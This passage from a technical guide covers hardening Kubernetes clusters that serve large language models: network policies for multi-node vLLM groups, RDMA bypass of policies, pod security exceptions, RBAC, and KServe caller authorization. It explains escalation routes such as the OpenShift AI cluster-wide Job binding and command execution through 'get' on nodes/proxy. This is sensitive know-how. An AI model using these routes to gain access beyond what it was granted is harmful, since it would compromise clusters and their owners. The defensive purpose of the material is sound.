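| gRPC | Takes requests and control commands | None, off by default | Same address as the web server |

The two local addresses work only within one pod, so an operator who spreads vLLM over several pods has to change them, which exposes the ports to the cluster.

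torch.distributed is the part of the PyTorch library that connects processes working on one model. It accepts connections from anywhere, has no authorization and sends its messages unencrypted. PyTorch's developers chose this for speed and expect operators to protect the network. vLLM can open the same store when it runs on a single machine, so the original vLLM pod may have it too, behind the policy that admits callers only on port 8000.

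If the gRPC port is open, a caller without credentials can run the model, pause it or, in some configurations, shut down the engine. Operators who don't need gRPC should leave it off.

### The ZeroMQ exposure

vLLM also uses ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to send data from the main machine to the others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a flaw in versions from 0.5.2 until the fix in 0.8.5. The main machine opened its ZeroMQ socket on every network interface, so anyone who could reach the machine could connect and receive the same messages as the workers. vLLM opened this socket in every multi-node deployment, although it used it only when several machines shared the calculations within each layer.

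The messages contained only internal descriptions of the data, although the record's title refers to data exposure. According to the advisory, these descriptions are useless to an attacker. The data itself travelled through torch.distributed. The greater danger was that an attacker could slow or block the main machine by connecting many times without reading the messages. The severity score of 7.5 out of 10 is based only on this loss of availability.

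The socket used a random port, so a firewall rule for a known port would not have helped operators who couldn't upgrade. A network policy that admitted only the other pods in the group would have blocked the attack without specifying a port.

### A policy for one serving group

LeaderWorkerSet's example doesn't specify a label for this purpose, so the administrator gives all four pods the label "serving-group: large-chat". This policy lets them talk to each other:

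```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: serving-group
  namespace: llm-large
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      serving-group: large-chat
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          serving-group: large-chat
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          serving-group: large-chat
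```

Neither rule has a "ports" field, so each allows every port. Listing only 14579 and 29500 would block the random ports, and the group would probably fail to start. The "endPort" field can allow a range of ports, but Linux normally picks random ports between 32768 and 60999, so the range would have to include more than 28,000. A plugin that doesn't support "endPort" would open only the first port in the range. The range would also add little protection, since the policy already limits the callers to three trusted pods.

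The gateway still needs access to the leader on port 8000, which a copy of the "allow-gateway" policy in "llm-large" can grant with a podSelector that matches only the leader. If the workers look up the leader by name, the group also needs a copy of "allow-dns".

The new pods bring the cluster's total to 204. Before these policies, each of the four could receive connections from 203 others, which makes 812 pairs of caller and target. The policies allow 12 pairs within the group and 2 from the gateway pods to the leader. A rule that lets Prometheus reach the leader brings the total to 15.

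llm-d's prefill and decode pods would all need the same label, because they exchange the cache. Two unrelated models should have different labels, or a break-in at one would expose the internal channels of the other.

The policy provides no protection within a group. vLLM can also coordinate its machines through Ray, a distributed computing system, and it then treats the whole Ray cluster as equally trusted. By default, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, including any access tokens. Operators can list variables to withhold, but anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on all of its machines.

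### Traffic that the network plugin doesn't see

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. llm-d's *Remote Direct Memory Access (RDMA) and Networking Configuration* explains that a decode pod reads the cache directly from the prefill pod's GPU, without the prefill pod taking an active part.

Turning RDMA off would bring this traffic back under the network policy, but the first token would take much longer to arrive. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* reports about 98 seconds to the first token when the transfer fell back to ordinary TCP on AWS machines, and about 0.2 seconds at best over Amazon's RDMA network with a small model. The guide doesn't name the model in the slower test, so the comparison is rough.

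Kubernetes guarantees only that network policies filter TCP, UDP and SCTP. InfiniBand, a common type of RDMA network, uses none of them. RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet, usually wraps its messages in UDP packets, but the network card builds and sends these packets itself, so they bypass the node's kernel, where most plugins filter traffic. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* page doesn't mention RDMA, so an administrator should assume policies don't cover it unless a test shows otherwise.

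Pods often reach the RDMA network through a secondary interface, an extra network connection with its own address. A program called Multus usually attaches this interface. The main network plugin normally enforces policies only on the interface it created, so even TCP traffic can bypass them. The torch.distributed store listens on every interface, so another pod on the RDMA network could connect to it through the secondary interface despite the "serving-group" policy. Setting VLLM_HOST_IP to the pod's main address, as vLLM recommends, doesn't necessarily stop the store from listening on the other interfaces.

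Some operators instead set `hostNetwork: true`, which lets a pod use all of its node's network cards. With most plugins, the `serving-group` policy then no longer protects the pod, and its internal ports are open on the node's address.

| Traffic | Does a NetworkPolicy cover it? | What can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| TCP on the pods' main addresses | Yes | The "serving-group" policy |
| TCP on a secondary interface | Usually not | A separate network for the group |
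| RDMA | Assume not | A separate network and control over who gets RDMA devices |
| Pods on the host network | Usually only as node traffic | A firewall on the node |

Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configuring RoCE networking for distributed LLM deployments* recommends putting RDMA traffic on a dedicated VLAN, a separate network on the same switches. Red Hat lists this under performance tuning, but the VLAN also keeps out other machines if the switches enforce it. On InfiniBand, partitions serve the same purpose. The machines sharing a VLAN or partition can't be divided much further, because llm-d's deployment requires every RDMA card to reach every card on the other machines.

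An administrator can also limit which pods get RDMA devices. Pods request them in their specifications, much as they request GPUs, and a device plugin supplies them. A ResourceQuota in "apps" that sets "requests.rdma/ib" to 0 would stop client applications from requesting them under the name "rdma/ib". Every other namespace that doesn't need RDMA should have the same limit.

Secondary interfaces need a similar restriction, because a pod joins a Multus network by naming it in an annotation. llm-d's instructions for one type of accelerator define these networks in the "default" namespace, where pods from other namespaces can use them. Red Hat's examples put the definitions in the model's own namespace, which is safer provided that namespace isolation is also turned on in Multus.

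The network policy still helps to protect the RDMA transfer. A decode pod needs the data's location before it can read the cache, and llm-d's pods exchange this information over the regular network, by default on port 5557. An outsider blocked from that port would have to guess a memory address and a key. The key is only 32 bits long, so the policy does not replace a separate network.

Red Hat tests RDMA between two pods with the program ib_write_bw. An administrator can run the same test from a pod that has RDMA access but is outside the group, and it should fail.

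### What RDMA asks of the pod

llm-d and NVIDIA ask for different rights:

| Setup | Capabilities added | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| llm-d, general RDMA | IPC_LOCK, SYS_RAWIO, NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW | None |
| llm-d, GPU-initiated RDMA on Google Cloud | Not needed separately | Privileged mode |
| NVIDIA, InfiniBand | IPC_LOCK, SYS_RESOURCE | Root user |
| NVIDIA, minimum for RDMA | IPC_LOCK | None |

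The baseline standard allows none of these capabilities and forbids privileged mode, so Kubernetes would reject all four setups in a baseline namespace.

According to NVIDIA, a program needs IPC_LOCK when the network card accesses its memory directly, because the data has to stay in one place. The program has to lock that memory, and Linux limits how much it can lock unless it has IPC_LOCK. A program that misuses IPC_LOCK can starve the node of memory, but the capability doesn't give it access to other programs' data.

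The other three capabilities on llm-d's general list are more dangerous. SYS_RAWIO gives low-level access to hardware, NET_ADMIN lets a program reconfigure the pod's network, and NET_RAW lets it forge packets. llm-d doesn't explain why each is necessary. Both projects use the same transfer library, so NVIDIA's shorter list suggests that a cache transfer can work without these three.

The DeepSeek-R1 deployment needs more privileges than a cache transfer does, because the GPUs themselves start the RDMA operations that reach the experts. On Google Cloud, llm-d requires privileged mode for this.

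### A narrow exception

Before making an exception, the company should check whether its workload needs RDMA. NVIDIA tested separate prefill and decode pods with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The separate pods produced 22% more output than a combined server with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but no more with prompts of 1,000 tokens. NVIDIA recommends combined servers where RDMA isn't available. The support chatbot would probably gain nothing from separate pods because its questions are short, but the contract summariser might benefit.

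If RDMA is necessary, the pods may still be able to run without the extra capability, IPC_LOCK. Azure's Kubernetes nodes limit each container to 64 KiB of locked memory, and llm-d installs a plugin on the nodes that raises this limit. IPC_LOCK gets around the same limit, so the pods may no longer need it. llm-d doesn't confirm this, so it needs testing. If the pods work without IPC_LOCK, they can meet the baseline standard and run as an ordinary user.

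If it doesn't work, the pods need IPC_LOCK and usually have to run as root, because Linux normally removes an added capability when a non-root user starts a program. A user namespace probably won't help, because the kernel checks for IPC_LOCK outside it.

Kubernetes has no standard level between baseline and privileged. Its documentation advises defining such exceptions case by case rather than always falling back on privileged. The administrator therefore turns off enforcement for "llm-large" but keeps the reports:

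```
kubectl label --overwrite namespace llm-large \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=privileged \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn=baseline \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit=baseline
```

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy then restores the most important restrictions:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: multi-node-serving
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
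  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !object.spec.?hostNetwork.orValue(false) &&
      !object.spec.?hostPID.orValue(false) &&
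      !object.spec.?hostIPC.orValue(false)
    message: Do not share the node's network, processes or memory.
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
        !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false) &&
        !c.?securityContext.?allowPrivilegeEscalation.orValue(true) &&
        c.?securityContext.?capabilities.?drop.orValue([])
          .exists(d, d == "ALL") &&
        c.?securityContext.?capabilities.?add.orValue([])
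          .all(a, a == "IPC_LOCK"))
    message: Drop all capabilities and add back only IPC_LOCK.
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?securityContext.?seccompProfile.?type
        .orValue("") == "RuntimeDefault" &&
      variables.containers.all(c,
        !c.?securityContext.?seccompProfile.hasValue())
    message: Use the standard seccomp filter for the whole pod.
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
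        has(v.emptyDir) || has(v.persistentVolumeClaim))
    message: Use only emptyDir and persistentVolumeClaim volumes.
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([]).size() == 0
    message: Do not add debugging containers.
```

The policy needs a binding to the "llm-large" namespace, in the same form as the one for approved images, and the administrator should create it before relaxing the namespace's label. The image rule also needs a binding to this namespace.

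The volume rule stops pods from mounting files from the node's disk. It also rejects any pod that mounts a service account token, because Kubernetes delivers the token through another type of volume that the rule excludes. The administrator therefore has to turn off token mounting in the pod's specification.

Some baseline rules are missing, including those on host ports, health checks that name a host, and SELinux. The "audit" mode still records violations of these rules if the cluster keeps an audit log. Every pod in the group will produce an entry for IPC_LOCK, so an administrator should look for entries that mention anything else. Kyverno, a separate policy program, can enforce the whole baseline level with an exception for one capability, so the rules don't have to be copied by hand.

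Every pod in "llm-large" can use the exception, so only the serving group should run there. llm-d's standard installation puts its router in the same namespace as the model servers, so the router's pods could use the exception too.

This policy would reject llm-d's GPU-initiated RDMA on Google Cloud because it needs privileged mode. An operator who needs this kind of RDMA should reserve whole nodes for the group. The network plugin and other system programs still run on those nodes, so an attacker who took over the model server could steal their credentials. If those credentials carry broad rights, a separate cluster for the model is safer.

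## OpenShift AI: how one role binding opened a whole cluster

RBAC controls who can change the network policies and pod security labels that protect "llm". In September 2025, Red Hat disclosed that its OpenShift AI platform let anyone with an account create jobs in any namespace, which was enough to take over the whole cluster.

### How RBAC decides

An RBAC rule combines verbs with resources. The verbs "get", "list" and "watch" allow reading objects, while "create", "update", "patch" and "delete" allow changing them. A resource is a kind of object, such as pods. Some resources have subresources, which cover one part of an object or one operation on it. For example, "pods/log" is a pod's output, and "pods/exec" is for running a command in one of its containers. A rule for "pods" does not include "pods/exec", but a rule for "*" includes all resources and subresources.

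Kubernetes gives these rights to subjects, which can be users, groups or service accounts. As Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains, RBAC has four kinds of object. Roles and ClusterRoles contain the rules, while RoleBindings and ClusterRoleBindings connect them to subjects. The binding determines where the rights apply:

| Rules in a | Granted by a | Where the rights apply |
|---|---|---|
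| Role | RoleBinding | The Role's own namespace |
| ClusterRole | RoleBinding | The binding's namespace only |
| ClusterRole | ClusterRoleBinding | Every namespace, and objects outside namespaces, such as nodes |

The second combination lets an administrator write a set of rules once and grant it one namespace at a time.

When a developer tries to run a command in the vLLM pod, the API server checks the RoleBindings in "llm" and all ClusterRoleBindings for those that name her or one of her groups. RBAC allows the request only if at least one of these bindings grants "create" on "pods/exec" in "llm". Like NetworkPolicies, RBAC has no deny rules, so a narrow role cannot take away what a broader one grants.

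### The binding in OpenShift AI

OpenShift is Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, and OpenShift AI adds tools for developing, training and serving models. Data scientists use it through Jupyter notebooks, which run in pods. Its Kueue component queues batch jobs until the cluster has room for them.

Kueue has a ClusterRole for people who submit jobs. Kueue's *Setup RBAC* tells administrators to grant these permissions with a RoleBinding, to one team in that team's namespace. OpenShift AI granted the role with a binding equivalent to this:

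```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRoleBinding
metadata:
  name: kueue-batch-user-rolebinding
subjects:
- kind: Group
  name: system:authenticated
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
roleRef:
  kind: ClusterRole
  name: kueue-batch-user-role
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
```

The ClusterRoleBinding granted the role in every namespace to the group "system:authenticated", which contains every identity that the API server authenticates, including service accounts. According to Red Hat's bug report, even a notebook pod's service account could create Jobs anywhere in the cluster.

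### Why creating a pod lends its creator a service account

When someone creates a pod, the API server checks whether they may create pods in that namespace, but not whether they may use the service account named in the pod's specification. Any program in the pod can then use that account's rights.

The right to create a Job, a Deployment or any other object that produces pods has the same effect, because a controller then creates the pod for her.

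RBAC has a check to stop users from giving themselves more rights. A user normally can't write a role that contains rights she lacks, or bind herself to one, unless she has the special verbs "escalate" or "bind". Creating a pod doesn't trigger this check, because it doesn't change any role or binding. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* tells administrators to understand such routes to greater privileges before they design permissions.

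In OpenShift AI, an attacker could create a Job in a namespace used by the cluster's management software and run it under a powerful service account there. According to Red Hat's report, the attacker could then move on to accounts with more privileges and finally get root access to the machines that manage the cluster.

The other mechanisms would have done little to prevent this. Pod Security Admission doesn't check which service account a pod uses, so even a pod that meets the restricted standard can hold a powerful token. A network policy could block the pod's access to the API server, but the management software in the same namespace needs that access.

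If the example cluster had the same binding and all 200 of its pods mounted their default tokens, an attacker who broke into any pod could create Jobs in every namespace. With a RoleBinding in "apps" for the developers' group instead, the developers could create Jobs only in "apps". The compromised chatbot couldn't create any, because its service account isn't in that group.

Even with the narrower binding, the developers can use every service account in "apps". Powerful service accounts should therefore be in namespaces where only administrators can create workloads. The same applies to Secrets, since a new pod can mount the Secrets in its namespace.

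### Severity and fix

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* scores the flaw 9.9 out of 10 but rates it "Important", the second-highest of the company's four levels, because the attacker needs an account. The company's *Severity ratings* excludes flaws that require authentication from the "Critical" level. The score is the better guide here because a shared data science platform may have hundreds of user accounts, and every pod with a token also has an account.

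Three Red Hat employees found the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10725* (2025) dates their report to September 19, 2025, and the disclosure to September 29. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of September 30, but that was only a day after the disclosure, so it is little evidence about later exploitation.

Red Hat's *RHSA-2025:16981* (2025) and three other notices from the day of disclosure announced fixed versions 2.16.3, 2.19.3, 2.21.1 and 2.22.2. MITRE also lists version 2.24 as affected until a later update. The operator for Open Data Hub, the open-source project behind OpenShift AI, had the flaw before version 3.0.0. A Kubernetes operator is a program that installs other software in a cluster and maintains its intended configuration.

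Red Hat first advised customers who couldn't upgrade to remove the binding, but it revised this advice on October 6 (The Hacker News, 2025). It now advises customers on 2.16 who don't need Kueue to turn that component off. For 2.19 and later, it advises them to set the operator to stop managing the binding, then point the binding at a group that doesn't exist.

Red Hat doesn't explain why it changed its advice, but a Kubernetes operator usually restores deleted objects, so the deletion it first recommended may not have lasted. Administrators who deleted the binding should check whether it has come back.

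### The same mistake in 2026

MITRE's *CVE-2026-10840* (2026) describes a similar binding in OpenShift Pipelines, Red Hat's system for building and deploying software. The binding gave "system:authenticated" write access to objects belonging to Kueue and to cert-manager, which issues certificates for encrypted connections. On clusters with Kueue, any user could delete other teams' queued work or change its priority. Any user could also make cert-manager, where it was installed, overwrite certificates, including the default one for the cluster's web traffic.

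Red Hat also rated this flaw Important, with a score of 7.1. According to the flaw's record, the operator may undo a manual correction.

Both bindings are easy to find with this command, which lists each ClusterRoleBinding with its groups:

```
kubectl get clusterrolebindings -o wide | \
  grep -E 'system:(authenticated|unauthenticated|serviceaccounts)'
```

A plain Kubernetes cluster has four such bindings by default. Three let users see which kinds of object the API server offers, read its version and health, and check their own permissions. The fourth lets service accounts fetch the public keys for verifying service account tokens. OpenShift adds more. Any binding that lets one of these groups create or change other objects needs an explanation. The same search on RoleBindings, with "-A" to include every namespace, finds grants limited to one namespace.

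### Reaching the model server without the gateway

Several permissions let a person reach vLLM through the API server, so neither the gateway's key check nor its list of permitted paths applies. The network policies in "llm" stop only some of these connections:

| Permission | How the connection reaches vLLM | Does the ingress policy apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "create" on pods/exec | A command starts inside the container and connects to port 8000 locally | No |
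| "create" on pods/portforward | The node opens a connection from within the pod's own network | No |
| "get" or "create" on pods/proxy or services/proxy | The API server connects to the pod's address | Usually yes |

Exec is the most powerful of these permissions. The API server passes an exec request to the kubelet on vLLM's node, and the kubelet has the container runtime start the command in vLLM's container. The command can send prompts to vLLM, read the server's API key if it is in an environment variable, and read the model's weights. An egress policy still limits which other machines the command can contact.

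**Port forwarding** creates a tunnel from the person's computer to a port in the pod, also through the API server and the kubelet. The last part of the connection starts inside the pod's own network, so the network plugin has no incoming connection to filter. The person can send requests to /invocations without a key, and the gateway's logs won't record them. The API server can log that someone opened the tunnel, but not what passed through it.

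**The API server's proxy** opens a normal connection from the API server to the pod. The policies in "llm" admit only the gateway and Prometheus, so they should block it. There are exceptions. In a small test cluster, the API server may run on vLLM's own node, which a policy cannot block. Some managed clusters send this traffic through a pod in "kube-system", so a policy that admits that whole namespace would let it in. An administrator with access to the proxy can test this:

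```
kubectl get --raw \
  /api/v1/namespaces/llm/services/vllm:8000/proxy/version
```

If the policy works, the command returns an error instead of vLLM's version number. As with the earlier tests, the administrator should also run it before applying the policy.

Through the proxy, a person with only "get" can read pages such as /metrics but can't send a prompt, which requires a POST request and therefore "create". However, "get" on "pods/exec" became enough to run commands when kubectl began to use WebSocket, a type of connection that always starts with a GET request. According to the security researcher Helton, Kubernetes 1.35 fixed this by always checking for "create". On older versions, administrators should grant neither verb on "pods/exec" to anyone who shouldn't run commands.

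Someone who can update "pods/ephemeralcontainers" can also add a debugging container to the running vLLM pod. The container shares the pod's network address, so it can connect to port 8000 locally, and an ingress policy doesn't apply to that connection.

Kubernetes' built-in "edit" role is too broad for "llm". It includes exec, port forwarding and both kinds of proxy, and lets its holders read Secrets and change NetworkPolicies. An engineer who occasionally needs a shell in the vLLM pod can get a separate binding. RBAC bindings don't expire, so the administrator has to delete it afterwards. Deleting it doesn't close an open session, because the API server checks the permission only when the session starts.

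### Monitoring agents and nodes/proxy

Monitoring agents often have a permission that can be used to run commands in every pod. They collect metrics from the kubelet's API on each node, usually on port 10250. This API also provides lists of pods and container logs, and it can run commands in any container on the node. For years, a single permission, "nodes/proxy", covered most of the API.

Many administrators gave monitoring agents only "get" on "nodes/proxy", assuming that this allowed only reading. Helton showed that it also allows running commands. The kubelet derives the RBAC verb from the request's HTTP method, so it treats a WebSocket connection as "get" even if the connection then runs a command. It doesn't check for "create". Helton tested this on Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35. A POST request for the same command failed because the kubelet treated it as "create".

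Suppose the Prometheus pod in the example cluster had this permission and could reach the kubelets on all 10 nodes. An attacker who took over Prometheus could run commands in all 200 pods, including vLLM. The ingress policy on "llm" wouldn't help, since the commands would arrive through the kubelet. According to the Kubernetes documentation, direct requests to the kubelet also bypass admission control and the API server's audit log. The log may include the kubelet's check of Prometheus's permission, but not the commands the attacker ran.

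Helton found 69 Helm charts that mention the permission, including charts for Datadog and Grafana's Loki. Some use it only when an operator turns on a particular feature, so the number of affected installations is unknown.

### The dispute over read access

Helton reported the behaviour to the Kubernetes Security Team on November 1, 2025. On January 23, 2026, the team replied that it was working as intended and would not get a CVE number. Helton published the findings and the team's reply three days later.

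The team agreed that "nodes/proxy" is risky, but it objected to adding a special check for commands. Both the kubelet and the API server would need one, and the team thought this double check would be fragile and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring agents narrower permissions so that they no longer need "nodes/proxy".

Helton made three points in response. Kubernetes 1.35 had already added a second check for "pods/exec", which had the same problem. The kubelet already assigns separate permissions to some paths, so a separate permission for commands would fit the existing design. And the new permissions don't change what "get" on "nodes/proxy" allows, so any agent that keeps that permission remains dangerous.

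Helton also argues, less convincingly, that requests through the API server and requests sent directly to the kubelet are subject to different rules. The evidence is that a request through the API server was refused while a direct one succeeded. But the refused request was a POST and the successful one was a WebSocket connection, so the difference in request type may explain the result. The team's reply suggests that the API server's route to the kubelet has the same gap.

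Helton and the Kubernetes project agree on what the permission allows. On January 28, two days after Helton published, the project revised its documentation to warn that "get" on "nodes/proxy" is not read-only. The team has a reasonable case for retiring the permission instead of patching it, but existing clusters remain exposed until their owners change the roles. Vulnerability scanners may not flag the problem because it has no CVE number.

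This command lists the ClusterRoles that may include the permission:

```
kubectl get clusterroles -o json | jq -r '.items[]
  | select(any(.rules[]?.resources[]?;
      . == "nodes/proxy" or . == "*/proxy" or . == "*"))
  | .metadata.name'
```

The results will include "cluster-admin" and several built-in roles whose names begin with "system:". The other roles are worth reviewing, especially those bound to a service account.

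Blocking port 10250 helps, but a network policy can block it only partly. It can stop the Prometheus pod from reaching the kubelets on the other nine nodes, but not the one on its own node, because traffic between a pod and its own node is exempt. An agent that runs on every node needs only that exempt connection, so removing the permission is safer.

### The finer permissions in Kubernetes 1.36

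The narrower permissions became stable in version 1.36, and administrators can no longer turn them off. Kubernetes announced this in April 2026 and listed the permission for each part of the kubelet's API. The most relevant for monitoring are:

| What the agent reads from the kubelet | Permission |
|---|---|
| Metrics | nodes/metrics |
| Resource statistics | nodes/stats |
| The node's own logs | nodes/log |
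| The list of pods | nodes/pods |
| Health | nodes/healthz |
| The kubelet's configuration | nodes/configz |
| Anything else, including container logs | nodes/proxy |

"nodes/metrics" and "nodes/stats" are older than this feature, so an agent that reads only measurements usually doesn't need "nodes/proxy", even on earlier versions. The permissions for pods, health and configuration are newer and have been on by default since Kubernetes 1.33.

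After the upgrade, an agent that has "nodes/proxy" can still run commands, so the administrator has to replace that permission in its role. If an agent requests the list of pods without having "nodes/pods", the kubelet also checks for "nodes/proxy" and accepts it, which keeps older agents working.

The table also shows that a log collector still needs "nodes/proxy" if it fetches container logs directly from the kubelet. It can instead read them through the API server with "get" on "pods/log", which doesn't let it run commands. Many collectors read the log files on the node's disk, but that requires a hostPath volume, which the baseline standard forbids.

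### Roles for the example cluster

The company needs roles for its application developers, for the people who operate the model and for Prometheus. The developers manage their own applications in "apps":

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: app-developer
  namespace: apps
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
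- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["services", "configmaps"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: app-developers
  namespace: apps
subjects:
- kind: Group
  name: app-developers
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
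roleRef:
  kind: Role
  name: app-developer
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
```

In "apiGroups", "apps" refers to the Kubernetes API group that contains Deployments. Its match with the namespace's name is a coincidence. The empty string refers to the core group, which contains pods and Services. The developers need no rights in "llm" because their applications call the model through the gateway.

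The model operator can install a new version of vLLM but can't create other workloads:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: model-operator
  namespace: llm
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["vllm"]
  verbs: ["update", "patch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
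- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

A RoleBinding in "llm" gives this role to the group "model-operators", in the same form as the one for developers.

RBAC can limit the operator to one Deployment but not to certain fields in it, so she can still change the pod's service account, image or command. Denying her exec therefore doesn't fully keep her out of the pod. But her changes have to pass admission control, including the rule about approved images, and the API server can log them. The "llm" namespace should also contain no service account with rights that she shouldn't have.

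Prometheus needs two roles. Nodes don't belong to a namespace, so the permission to read their metrics has to be in a ClusterRole:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: node-metrics-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes/metrics"]
  verbs: ["get"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
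kind: ClusterRoleBinding
metadata:
  name: prometheus-node-metrics
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: prometheus
  namespace: monitoring
roleRef:
  kind: ClusterRole
  name: node-metrics-reader
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: pod-discovery
  namespace: llm
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
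```

The second role lets Prometheus find the current address of the vLLM pod. It needs a RoleBinding in "llm" that names the same service account. Prometheus needs no RBAC permission to read vLLM's own metrics, because it gets them directly from the pod. Anyone with the "pod-discovery" role can also read the environment variables written into a pod's specification, so credentials shouldn't be stored there.

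### Checking the roles

The command "kubectl auth can-i" asks the API server whether an identity may do something, without doing it. An administrator can use the option "--as" to ask on behalf of someone else. For each role, these commands test one action that the API server should allow and one that it should refuse:

```
# Application developer
kubectl auth can-i create deployments.apps -n apps \
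  --as=dana --as-group=app-developers              # yes
kubectl auth can-i create pods --subresource=exec -n llm \
  --as=dana --as-group=app-developers              # no

# Model operator
kubectl auth can-i patch deployments.apps/vllm -n llm \
  --as=maria --as-group=model-operators            # yes
kubectl auth can-i create pods --subresource=portforward -n llm \
  --as=maria --as-group=model-operators            # no

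# Prometheus
kubectl auth can-i get nodes --subresource=metrics \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:monitoring:prometheus # yes
kubectl auth can-i get nodes --subresource=proxy \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:monitoring:prometheus # no
```

The subresource needs its own option because kubectl would read "pods/exec" as a pod named "exec", and could then answer "no" even for someone allowed to run commands. A misspelt group also produces a "no", since Kubernetes doesn't check whether a group exists, so each check that should return "no" needs to be paired with one for the same group that should return "yes".

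The administrator can replace the verb and resource with "--list" to see everything an identity may do in a namespace. The "--as" option also works with other kubectl commands. Kubernetes (2017) uses it to try listing Deployments as another user, and the error message includes the user, the action and the namespace. This kind of test is best limited to read-only commands, because the API server carries out any request it allows.

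A "yes" from the command means only that the request is authorized, so Pod Security Admission may still reject the pod. The command also doesn't account for indirect access. It will report that the model operator can't create pods in "llm", even though a controller creates them when she changes the vLLM Deployment.

One more test uses an invented user who belongs to none of the company's groups:

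```
kubectl auth can-i create jobs.batch -n kube-system --as=test-user
```

The answer should be "no". The API server automatically treats this user as a member of "system:authenticated", so the answer would have been "yes" on a cluster with the faulty OpenShift AI binding.

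## KServe: using RBAC to decide who may call a model

RBAC controls who can change the vLLM Deployment or open a shell in its pod, but not who can send requests to the model, because those requests go straight to port 8000 and bypass the API server. A proxy in front of the model can still use RBAC. It checks with the API server whether the caller has a certain permission on the Kubernetes object that represents the model, and forwards the request only if the caller does. The model-serving system KServe works with such a proxy in OpenShift AI and Open Data Hub.

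### The current design

KServe represents a language model as an LLMInferenceService object, which specifies the weights, the number of copies and the GPUs. KServe creates the vLLM pods from this object. According to Red Hat's *Enabling authentication and authorization for an LLM inference service*, OpenShift AI 3.0 and later check callers automatically if an administrator has configured Red Hat Connectivity Link. Connectivity Link includes Authorino, a program that makes access decisions for the gateway. An annotation on the LLMInferenceService re-enables the check after someone has disabled it, so anyone who can edit the object can probably also disable the check.

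Older guides may describe a different setup. Red Hat (2024) first combined Authorino with KServe in OpenShift AI 2.9 and has since retired KServe's Serverless mode. Customers must move off that mode before upgrading to 3.0. The check is not automatic for every kind of model. Red Hat's *Deploying models* describes token authentication as an optional setting in the dashboard's deployment wizard.

### How the proxy checks one request

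Suppose the company in the example now manages its models with KServe. The "llm" namespace contains two model objects, "chat" and "contracts", and the support chatbot may call only "chat". The chatbot's pod runs under its own service account, "support-chatbot", in "apps". Its credential is a service account token, a signed text that states which account it belongs to. (The tokens that a language model reads and writes are unrelated.)

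1. The chatbot sends its question to https://models.example.com/llm/chat/v1/chat/completions, with the service account token in the "Authorization" header.
2. The gateway holds the request and passes its details to Authorino, which takes the model's namespace and name from the path.
3. Authorino sends the token to the API server in a TokenReview, a request to identify a token's owner. The API server checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and returns the name "system:serviceaccount:apps:support-chatbot" with the account's groups.
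4. Authorino sends a SubjectAccessReview, which asks whether this identity may perform a given action on a given object. The API server evaluates its RBAC bindings and returns yes or no.
5. The gateway forwards the question to vLLM or refuses it. A caller with no token or an invalid one gets error 401. A caller with a valid token but no permission normally gets error 403.

The fourth step looks like this, including the answer that the API server fills in under "status":

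```yaml
apiVersion: authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: SubjectAccessReview
spec:
  user: system:serviceaccount:apps:support-chatbot
  groups:
  - system:serviceaccounts
  - system:serviceaccounts:apps
  - system:authenticated
  resourceAttributes:
    group: serving.kserve.io
    resource: llminferenceservices
    namespace: llm
    name: chat
    verb: get
status:
  allowed: true
```

The proxy's service account needs permission to create both kinds of review. Kubernetes has a built-in ClusterRole for this, "system:auth-delegator", which grants nothing else.

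Every question to the model can thus cause two requests to the API server. They add little delay to an answer that takes several seconds, and proxies can cache the results. But if the API server fails, the gateway can't check new callers, so they can't reach the model even though it is still running.

### Allowing one model and refusing another

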